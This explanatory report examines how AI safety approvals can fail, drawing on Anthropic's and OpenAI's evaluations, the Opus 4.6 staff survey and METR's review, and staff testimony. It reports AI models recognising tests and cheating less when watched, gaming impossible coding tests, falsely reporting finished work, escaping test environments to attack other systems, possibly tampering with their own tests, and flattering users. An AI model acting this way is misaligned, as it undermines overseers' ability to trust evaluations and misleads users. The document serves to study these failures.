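A benchmark is *saturated* when models score so close to the top that their scores no longer show which model is more capable. The security exercises in the Thursday example were saturated, and Claude Opus 4.6 came close to causing the same problem in AI research, where it roughly reached the fixed scores Anthropic had set.

The same problem came up with Mythos 5.1. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of the model without refusal training scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and its targets were simulated people. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 mark at which Anthropic considers a result notable.

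A saturated test can still be useful for a lower threshold, because a poor score would be reassuring, but a high score doesn't show how much further the model's ability goes. For its higher biology threshold, Anthropic gave weight to shortcomings that no single score captures, such as poor strategic judgement and a lack of original ideas. So a signer may have to rely more on expert opinion as models become more dangerous.

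Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the system card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and writes that such threshold decisions remain "a function of vibes". He agrees with Anthropic about the biology threshold and thinks most of these decisions turn out well. But he complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what higher number would have changed its answer, and he isn't convinced that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

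### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can undermine even a benchmark that is hard enough. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected a test and temporarily cut emissions.

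A deliberately naive safety case for a coding assistant illustrates the danger. It starts with a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1 per cent of the time. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance of misalignment falls below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant could recognise every test and behave well in all of them, the 1,000 passes would not be evidence of alignment, and the chance of misalignment would still be 50 per cent. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that a misaligned assistant had this ability, the chance of misalignment after the tests would still be about 9 per cent.

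A model doesn't always write down its suspicions, so Anthropic also looks for signs of them inside the network. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29 per cent of transcripts the model privately considered that it might be in a test. In 6.5 per cent of individual turns, the internal signals suggested awareness but the text did not. The reverse was true in only 0.8 per cent, so a reviewer who read only the text would have missed most of the clear cases.

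*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), reports a later measure of how often a model's awareness of being tested affected what it did. By this measure, it did so in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The April figure comes from a different method, so it can't be used to extend the trend backwards. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a signer knows that the tests are distorted but can't correct for it.

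Another pseudonymous writer, peralice (2026), ran a direct check in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In a test that tempted it to cheat, it cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative, and telling a model that it is being tested isn't the same as letting it guess. If the result holds up, though, a test that the model recognised could understate cheating almost fivefold.

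Anthropic acknowledges that the new models' suspicion makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Its August *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts, Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports. It also monitors training, reviews how staff use the models and brings in outside testers, though outside tests can be inconclusive, as Apollo Research's were for Opus 4.6.

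### When AI does the research

Developers already use AI for some of this work, and Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug its own tests. For Mythos 5.1, the company ran about 4,100 audit sessions in which Claude Mythos 5 or a variant of it probed another model. Mythos 5 also judged the results, and another instance of it then reviewed a near-final draft of the alignment assessment. If Mythos 5 tends to overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour, it could do so at all three stages. Human experts were a partial safeguard, but they read only hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts Anthropic generated.

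Bowkis and colleagues expect this volume to pressure reviewers to work quickly. If AI agents produce 500 results in the week before a launch, and a reviewer needs two hours to check each one properly, the reviewer can check 20 of them, or 4 per cent, in a 40-hour week. If the company plans its launches around how fast AI can do the research, the time for checking shrinks without anyone deciding to check less.

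The errors may also be unfamiliar. An AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, and a reviewer might not think to look for it. Some arguments could eventually become too complex for people to follow.

Training can make the remaining errors harder to find. If developers reward AI for research that human judges approve of, they train away the mistakes that judges notice and leave the ones they miss. Current models still make many mistakes that reviewers can catch fairly easily. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29 per cent of samples, according to developers' figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues. A signer can't assume that future models' mistakes will be as easy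 to catch.

In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith thinks that much of this research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and that AI could use experiments to improve the methods for checking the rest. He worries more about conceptual work, which people can do little to check except think it over. He also points out that a reviewer usually has reason to believe a human colleague was trying to get a study right. There may be less evidence of that with an AI author, so the study itself needs closer checking.

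### Buying something whose quality stays hidden

Economists use the term *credence goods*, from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), for goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying them. For example, a driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair still doesn't know whether it needed the repair.

If a model launches and nothing goes wrong, the signer of its safety assessment can't tell whether the specialists were right or lucky. When the chance of a serious flaw is 2 per cent, about 98 launches in 100 would be free of one even if nobody had tested anything. A careless testing team could therefore build up a long record of apparent success. So could an overcautious one, because the signer can't tell whether three extra weeks of testing prevented a disaster or wasted time.

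In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Dulleck and Kerschbamer examine when markets for such goods keep experts honest. Under certain conditions, it is enough that the customer can verify which treatment the expert provided, or that the expert is liable if the treatment was insufficient. Verification helps an AI signer less, because records can prove that three weeks of exercises took place but not that three weeks were enough. Even an honest specialist may also not know whether a model is scheming, whereas a mechanic generally knows whether the gearbox needed replacing.

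The comparison has limits, because some faults do come to light. While preparing results for Mythos 5.1, the testing company Gray Swan found that some runs in earlier system cards had used the wrong setting. The runs tested attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. Gray Swan had labelled them "without thinking", but the models had been able to reason at length before answering. Anthropic published corrected results, but readers of the earlier cards had no obvious way to spot the mistake.

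### Whether distrust protects the signer

People rarely accept work at face value when they distrust its source. If signers know that some AI-written research is bad but can't tell which, they may give all of it less weight. The main result would then be a lot of research that hardly changes anyone's mind, and false confidence would be a smaller danger than Bowkis and colleagues suggest.

In the worked example, a wary signer might divide the odds of scheming by 1.1 instead of 2 for each favourable result. After ten results, the signer would put the chance of scheming at 8.8 per cent. This is too cautious, as the objection predicts, because the evidence justifies 2.5 per cent. But after 100 results, the same discount would give a chance of about 0.002 per cent, while the evidence would still justify about 2.4 per cent because the results share an assumption. Discounting each result separately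 therefore fails once AI can produce enough of them. The signer has to limit how much all the results together can change their estimate, which requires some idea of what the results have in common.

The signer must also decide by a deadline whether to approve or delay the launch, while a researcher who distrusts the evidence can remain undecided for years. If the company's last five models caused no serious harm, the signer probably started out believing that this one was safe too. A signer who distrusts the new evidence will keep that belief and approve the launch. An alarming result can also be easy to dismiss when everybody knows that AI-written studies are unreliable.

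The outcome therefore depends on what the company does when the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, and Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as past its lower biology threshold without being sure. Under such a rule, a signer who distrusts reassuring evidence will apply stronger safeguards, and the objection holds up fairly well. If a model can launch unless someone shows that it is dangerous, a signer with the same distrust will approve it. Even under the cautious rule, the signer still has to judge another set of test results, about whether the safeguards work.

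## What have safety staff said about pressure to approve?

Outsiders rarely see how a company approves a model, so the evidence that deadlines affect the decision comes largely from people who have worked there. Most of the detailed accounts are about OpenAI, partly because several of its former leaders and staff answered questions under oath in a lawsuit. Critics of the companies often conflate the claims that testing was short, that it was too short, and that pressure changed the decision, but the first can be true without the other two.

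### The GPT-4 test in India

The earliest account concerns a 2022 test in India. Microsoft tried out a then-unreleased version of GPT-4 there, as part of a new version of its Bing search engine, before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had approved it. The board was an internal body that reviewed new models before release, and OpenAI said it would approve decisions to deploy models above a certain level of ability. That gave it more formal power than today's Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations.

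A former OpenAI employee reported the test, and The New York Times published the story in June 2024. Microsoft first denied the test and then admitted it, so the employee's account is not the only evidence that it happened. Senator Warren's office (2024) described the denial and admission in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked him for a list of every product that had bypassed safety procedures.

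Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who testified in 2026, conceded that the India release carried little risk. But it was the board's job to decide whether the risk was small, and others decided that before the board could review the release. When a review is skipped and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one becomes easier, much as Moore and colleagues describe small compromises building up in auditing.

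### The exemption that Murati doubted

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competing AI company, sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. In recorded testimony under oath, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Verge. Murati had the board review the model anyway.

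Murati knew first-hand what Altman had told her, but she was less able to know whether he had lied or had misunderstood the lawyers. Altman testified that he didn't think he had misled people he did business with, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He also said he had not tried to deceive the directors who briefly removed him in 2023, and that he felt bad about "misunderstandings" with them.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the harsher claim that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one. If Murati was talking about the same model, her account contradicts the claim that there was no review, because she said she got it reviewed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Molo put his version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. Schizer replied that a nonprofit's board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned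 out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he had been asked to assume that Molo's version was true.

Murati runs a rival AI company, which gives her a reason to criticise OpenAI. But she said that her criticism concerned management, and she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023. Her main complaint was that he told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives*, 2026). If she is right about the exemption, the review took place only because a senior colleague didn't take the chief executive's word for it.

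OpenAI's board could have caught such a problem only if it knew about it. Tasha McCauley, who left the board in November 2023, said in a recorded deposition that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that board members had been extremely concerned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling them. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so a jury might reasonably want someone else to confirm her account.

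### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after testers compressed its safety evaluations into a single week, The Washington Post reported that July. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new preparedness rules. Three people familiar with the matter, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, told the Post that some of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The company had invited employees to a party for the model before testing began.

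A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, agreed that the tests had taken a week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough. The team had begun dry runs a few weeks before the launch. It had human evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and said the company would allow more time in future.

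The representative also described a fallback plan, agreed in April with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The company could then have acted on a bad result and kept its launch date, giving up only the improvements in the newer version. The plan would have helped less with an unclear result, like the one in the Thursday example.

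Many employees were dismayed to see the new procedure treated as an afterthought, although they expected the model to pass. None of the people quoted said the tests had found a danger that OpenAI ignored.

Two former employees who gave their names are often quoted alongside this story. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a team working on how to control far more advanced AI, resigned days after GPT-4o launched. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which was a comment on the company's culture rather than on any particular test. William Saunders, a research engineer, said he had noticed a pattern of safety work being rushed to meet a shipping date. He had resigned in February, three months before the launch, so his remarks support the view that the problem was older but can't confirm what happened that week in May.

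### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate its new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change reckless and said the company should be getting more cautious. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also reports that testing time fell from months to days. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the newly updated *Preparedness Framework*.

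Six months is about 26 times as long as a week, but testers didn't necessarily do 26 times as much work. A hundred testers working for a week put in roughly as many hours as four testers working for six months. Automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took a team days, and a model that differs little from one already tested may need less new work. But some discoveries still take time because testers learn how to get more out of a model as they use it, and adding people for one week is a poor substitute for that experience.

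A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so siloed that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was responsible. Such siloing limits what staff accounts can prove, because employees who don't know what the company promised can't easily say whether it broke the promise.

### Campbell's testimony and the verdict

Campbell testified in person on 7 May 2026. She had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to reduce them. She said the company had become less focused on research and more focused on products during her years there. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her it was dissolving the team. Its members could look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, so she left. She thought OpenAI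 would find it difficult to achieve its mission without that work.

OpenAI's lawyers asked her whether developing AI required the huge amounts of computing power that came with the company's Microsoft deals. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said OpenAI's mission did not necessarily need it. This part of her testimony is about where OpenAI put its money and people, which may well affect how much testing gets done, but it doesn't show that anyone approved a particular model too soon.

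Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and OpenAI director, testified for the company that in his experience it had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. But Kolter joined the board in August 2024, after the India test, Murati's dispute with Altman and the launch of GPT-4o.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, after the two- or three-year time limits on his claims had run out. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal. His claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so even a verdict on their merits might not have settled whether OpenAI rushed its tests. Because the jury ruled only on the time limits, its verdict is no reason to believe or disbelieve Murati or Campbell.

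### What Anthropic's staff have described

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who quit Anthropic in February 2026, made a more general complaint. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports him saying that the safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". His account is first-hand, but it is hard to assess without knowing which decisions he meant.

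Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted far more attention. *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that he had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so he was not on the safety staff. In a public statement, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026), he thought OpenAI staff had not taken the stakes to heart, while Anthropic staff understood the risks but felt they had to win the race because they expected rivals to be less careful.

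Yet Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he feared that pressure to race could later lead companies to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also said that paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessive and could help people justify pushing ahead. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up money by leaving two months before his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

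Two current employees backed parts of his warning. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic and was speaking personally, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. But The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that he considers today's models low risk. Someone can therefore share Hubinger's fears about future AI and still think Anthropic was right to approve every model it has released. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) took the warnings seriously but called them vague and impossible to validate.

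Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told British MPs in October that the company had "rigorous" safety processes and believed its deployed models were safe, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

Evidence about other developers is less direct. Andrew Strait, a former ethics and policy researcher at Google DeepMind, told The Washington Post in 2024 that the public had no meaningful assurance that companies followed their own policies. He was commenting on the industry and didn't describe a rushed approval at Google DeepMind. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that competition can reduce the influence of ethics teams even when companies keep them. He cites the departures of AI ethics researchers from Google and concerns about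 the controls on Meta's Llama models. But he works from company documents, public statements and reports, so his study offers an explanation but no new first-hand accounts. Because the trial centred on OpenAI's conduct, it brought out far more about that company than about its rivals, so the larger number of accounts from OpenAI doesn't show that it was the most careless.

### Warnings about tests that might escape

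The most specific link between a launch date and a safety decision comes from two anonymous OpenAI employees. They emailed senior executives months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (September 2026). The employees said no new security measures followed. The newspaper saw messages supporting parts of their account.

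OpenAI replied that it takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. It accepted that it needed to move faster on security and said it had slowed some AI development while it strengthened its research and testing. The New York Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

The extra monitoring might have prevented the break-in, but later events give some reason for doubt. OpenAI disclosed in September that new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from reaching the internet. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also reported that their models escaped from test environments and attacked other systems, so the weakness wasn't unique to one company's schedule. The emails also concern how to run tests safely, not whether to approve the finished assessment. Still, if the employees described the reply accurately, executives gave the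 launch date as their reason for carrying on.

### How far to trust the witnesses

Staff who resign in protest or call a reporter are not a random sample. Suppose a company has 200 safety staff, which was Kolter's figure for OpenAI. If 5 per cent of them would call even a well-run process rushed, a reporter could find ten critics at a company that had done nothing wrong. If the process were bad and 30 per cent objected, there would be 60. A reporter could easily find three anonymous sources in either case, so the details they give matter more than their number.

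Employees who stay also have a financial interest in the company. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that his stake was worth more than $50 million. OpenAI also had agreements under which departing staff could lose all their vested shares if they criticised it, until it said in May 2024 that it would stop using and enforcing them. Some people with serious complaints presumably kept quiet, but it is impossible to know how many. A later section covers the current legal protections for those who speak up.

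The trial introduced a different bias, because each side chose witnesses who would help its case. Musk's lawyers had no reason to call someone to describe an uneventful review. OpenAI did, but a detailed account would have revealed confidential test results. News outlets are also unlikely to report that a safety team found a problem and quickly got it fixed. The public record probably contains too few successes for anyone to work out how often the process fails.

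The best evidence is what companies admitted even though it made them look bad. Microsoft changed its account of what happened in India, and an OpenAI representative agreed that the GPT-4o tests took a week. Murati's testimony is somewhat more credible for a similar reason. She had supported Altman's return, and she criticized only his management.

### Short, too short, or decisive

The claim that testing was short is well supported for GPT-4o, where critics and the company gave the same figure. For 2025, it rests on the Financial Times' sources. The India test and the disputed exemption are about missing a review, which can happen however long testing lasts.

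It is much harder to establish whether the GPT-4o tests were too short. OpenAI's representative said that a week was enough to complete them, but a team can finish every test on its list and still not know whether a model is dangerous. The critics would have a stronger case if they could name something that a second week would have revealed. The lack of an obvious disaster doesn't prove that the tests were long enough, either. The representative also said of the experience, "Let's not do it again", which suggests that even people who defended the result thought the schedule was bad.

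There is less evidence still that pressure changed a decision. To show that it did, we would need to know what the company would have done without the deadline. With GPT-4o, staff expected a pass and had an older version ready, so a longer test might have led to the same launch a few weeks later. In Murati's case, the review went ahead. The emails about monitoring come closest to showing that pressure changed a decision, because the employees say that executives cited the schedule when declining to act. Companies' own written reviews can show more of the reasoning. The next section covers these, including OpenAI's review of a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

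Staff warnings sometimes stop a release. In late September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns that its researchers had raised. Tom Duff Gordon, a policy executive at the company, later told MPs that the model didn't refuse enough requests and hadn't made enough progress on alignment, and he cited the decision as proof that OpenAI was not "racing to the bottom". The decision is good evidence that a safety objection can stop a commercial launch. But OpenAI made it while under intense scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack, when another accident would have been unusually damaging, so it is weaker evidence of what the same researchers could have achieved under less scrutiny.

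## What do developers' own documents show about close calls?

Developers' own documents sometimes record what evidence a company had and how the company weighed it, details that staff accounts leave out. The most detailed public record of a close call concerns Claude Opus 4.6. Before releasing it in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, which would have crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

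### Benchmarks that no longer settled the question

On a set of small research projects, Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, just above Anthropic's rule-out threshold of 0.6. In another test, the model had to make code run faster. Anthropic treated a 300-fold speedup as equal to about 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup using experimental software. That was more than double its result with the usual set-up, so the standard test had missed much of what the model could do.

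Anthropic called its case that the model was below the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and admitted that it didn't know how far below the model was. It thought models would very probably cross the threshold in the near future.

Anthropic probably had only a fairly weak commercial motive to find that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. For a model that had crossed it, the policy then required only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company had contained the risks from misaligned goals. The promised sabotage risk report was meant to provide that case. Unless writing the report had turned up a problem, waiting for it would probably have delayed the launch by only a few days.

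### A survey of sixteen employees

With the benchmarks exhausted, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether better tools and software around the model could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, whose work might be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic included people in general research and maintenance roles.

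Unlike the benchmarks, the survey had no pass mark set in advance. Anthropic expected a model at the threshold to get many positive answers from staff in most or all areas of the company's work. Eleven people thought a replacement was unlikely within three months, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted those last five. Several had given answers that seemed to conflict, such as expecting the model to fail at week-long tasks even with human help. The company concluded that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could meet the threshold.

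The staff's reasons were that the model lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large bodies of code. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent.

Anthropic published both the original split and the final count in the system card. Later that month, its first Risk Report under the new policy gave only the final count and cited the card. Someone who read only the Risk Report would have thought the staff were unanimous from the start.

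### What METR found wrong with the survey

METR reviewed the part of the Risk Report on automated research. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, on terms that also let the company veto publication. METR (2026) published two versions of its review on 8 May, one about the report as it stood in late April and one that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections.

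The most serious fault was that the lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. METR suggested adding an option for "very unlikely", below 1 per cent, or letting people write in a number.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR also objected to how the staff survey was framed. Staff were told that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which could nudge people towards a low answer.

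METR was also sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their own work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. An error in that direction would strengthen Anthropic's case, since staff who overrate a model and still think it falls short are probably right. But METR was most doubtful that people could judge how good a model might become with better tools, especially if they had not used it for long.

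The sample was small too, though METR considered this a minor problem. If 17 per cent of all technical staff thought the threshold was within reach, a random group of 16 would have about a 5 per cent chance of including none of them. A larger survey would reduce this uncertainty, but it would still measure staff opinion rather than the model's ability.

One of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the reply as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought the accurate result was fifteen people below 50 per cent and one who had not answered, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

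### Following up only the worrying answers

Anthropic had a good reason to contact people whose answers contradicted each other, but it did not contact anyone who had given the reassuring answer. This is a mild form of optional stopping, because Anthropic stopped questioning each person once their answer was favourable.

Suppose that five of 16 people are worried, and that 30 per cent of people change their answer whenever a colleague asks them to reconsider, whichever answer they gave first. If the company asked only the five worried people to reconsider, it would end up with 3.5 worried people on average. If it asked all 16, it would end up with 6.8, because some of the other 11 would become worried.

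Random second thoughts are unlikely to explain the whole result, though. At least four of the five people at Anthropic changed their minds, which would happen only about 3 per cent of the time at that rate. Most of them had probably misread the question or formed a firmer view, unless they felt pressured to change their answers. METR considered whether they had, since an employee may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form. It found no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of them.

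Anthropic could have removed the doubt by checking all 16 sets of answers for contradictions. At least one person reported a 700 per cent gain in productivity. If that person also ticked "unlikely", Anthropic had as much reason to question those two answers as it had to question any of the five.

### A sound conclusion from inadequate evidence

METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that the Risk Report did not contain enough evidence to show this. It agreed partly because of its own tests and partly because people had used Opus 4.6 for months with no credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some of the problems as critical if the answers were not good enough.

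The two people who approved the model in early February could not have drawn on the months of public use, which came later. They did have some evidence that the Risk Report left out, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR also saw this kind of material and found it meaningful, but not enough without outside evidence.

Opus 4.6 is therefore the best-documented possible case of a hasty sign-off, but not a proven one, because METR was judging a broader claim than the signers were. The signers had to decide whether the model could replace a junior researcher, while the Risk Report argued that the chance of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low. METR noted that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing anybody, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR also agreed with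 the narrower claim, but it found significant weaknesses in the reasoning for both.

Anthropic's reasoning was stronger in its separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might undermine the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in that report generally clear.

### Testing under time pressure

The system card for Opus 4.6 has a short section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". Staff were short of time and had used the model extensively to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic warned that as schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A model with hidden aims could then tamper with its own tests.

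Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It thought its usual training was unlikely to produce dangerous, consistent hidden aims, and it had found no sign of such aims in the model. The second reason is less reassuring if the model had helped to repair the tests that looked for them.

An AI made a similar remark about the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic gave a near-final draft of the assessment to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and asked whether the draft fairly summarised the company's internal findings. According to Natural 20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7*, Mythos Preview wrote that staff had put the assessment together "under real time pressure" and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. Anthropic replied that it broadly agreed with the review's account of the limitations.

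In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz quotes an Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, on why such a review might be worth having. Thomas thought outsiders could more easily trust a company not to lie about an AI's answer than trust the company's own judgement of a messy question "whose answer you have pressures to think should resolve in your favor". Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wanted to see whether the AI would object to an unreasonable summary. Without that check, a favourable review may show only that the AI tends to agree.

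These passages show that staff worked under time pressure on at least two models. Neither passage mentions a test that anyone skipped or a result that more time would have changed. Anthropic wrote after Opus 4.6 that it was developing ways to reduce the risk, and staff faced the same pressure again when they assessed Opus 4.7.

### Whether candour makes a developer look worse

Critics can quote Anthropic on its time pressure because Anthropic wrote about it. If one developer discloses eight of the ten faults in its safety process and another discloses three of thirty, anyone who only counts admissions will think the second is safer. Good criticism also depends on disclosure. METR could find the missing answer only because Anthropic had shared details of the survey.

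Google disclosed much less when it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It offered the model free to the public within days but did not publish a model card, its summary of the model's tests and limitations, until 16 April. Google said that it considered the release experimental and had tested the model for safety. It may have tested the model before release, but for three weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether the approval had been a close call. The first version of the card was only a few pages long.

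Readers could protect themselves by assuming the worst about whatever a company leaves out. Companies with good results would then publish them to avoid suspicion, and staying silent would make a company look bad. This works only if readers know which results should exist. If they have never heard of an internal survey, they won't be suspicious when a company leaves it out.

Some faults are unknown even to the developer. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It relied partly on classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. In August it disclosed that the classifiers had had a gap for eleven months and revised its rating of the earlier risk, though to no higher than "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*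 (2026). The people who approved the earlier assessment had relied on a safeguard that was weaker than they thought, and outsiders know this only because Anthropic disclosed it.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

OpenAI has published an unusually frank account of an approval it regrets. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*: it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday the 25th, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began restoring the old version on Monday.

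OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it launched a model update. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the experts who spent time talking to the model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no test for it in the approval process.

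The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The favourable numbers were also less independent of the model's training than they looked. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this probably made the model more agreeable, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The trial with users also measured approval, through measures such as thumbs-up ratings and which answer people preferred, so it was poorly suited to revealing this problem. This is a much simpler form of the weakness of shared assumptions that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

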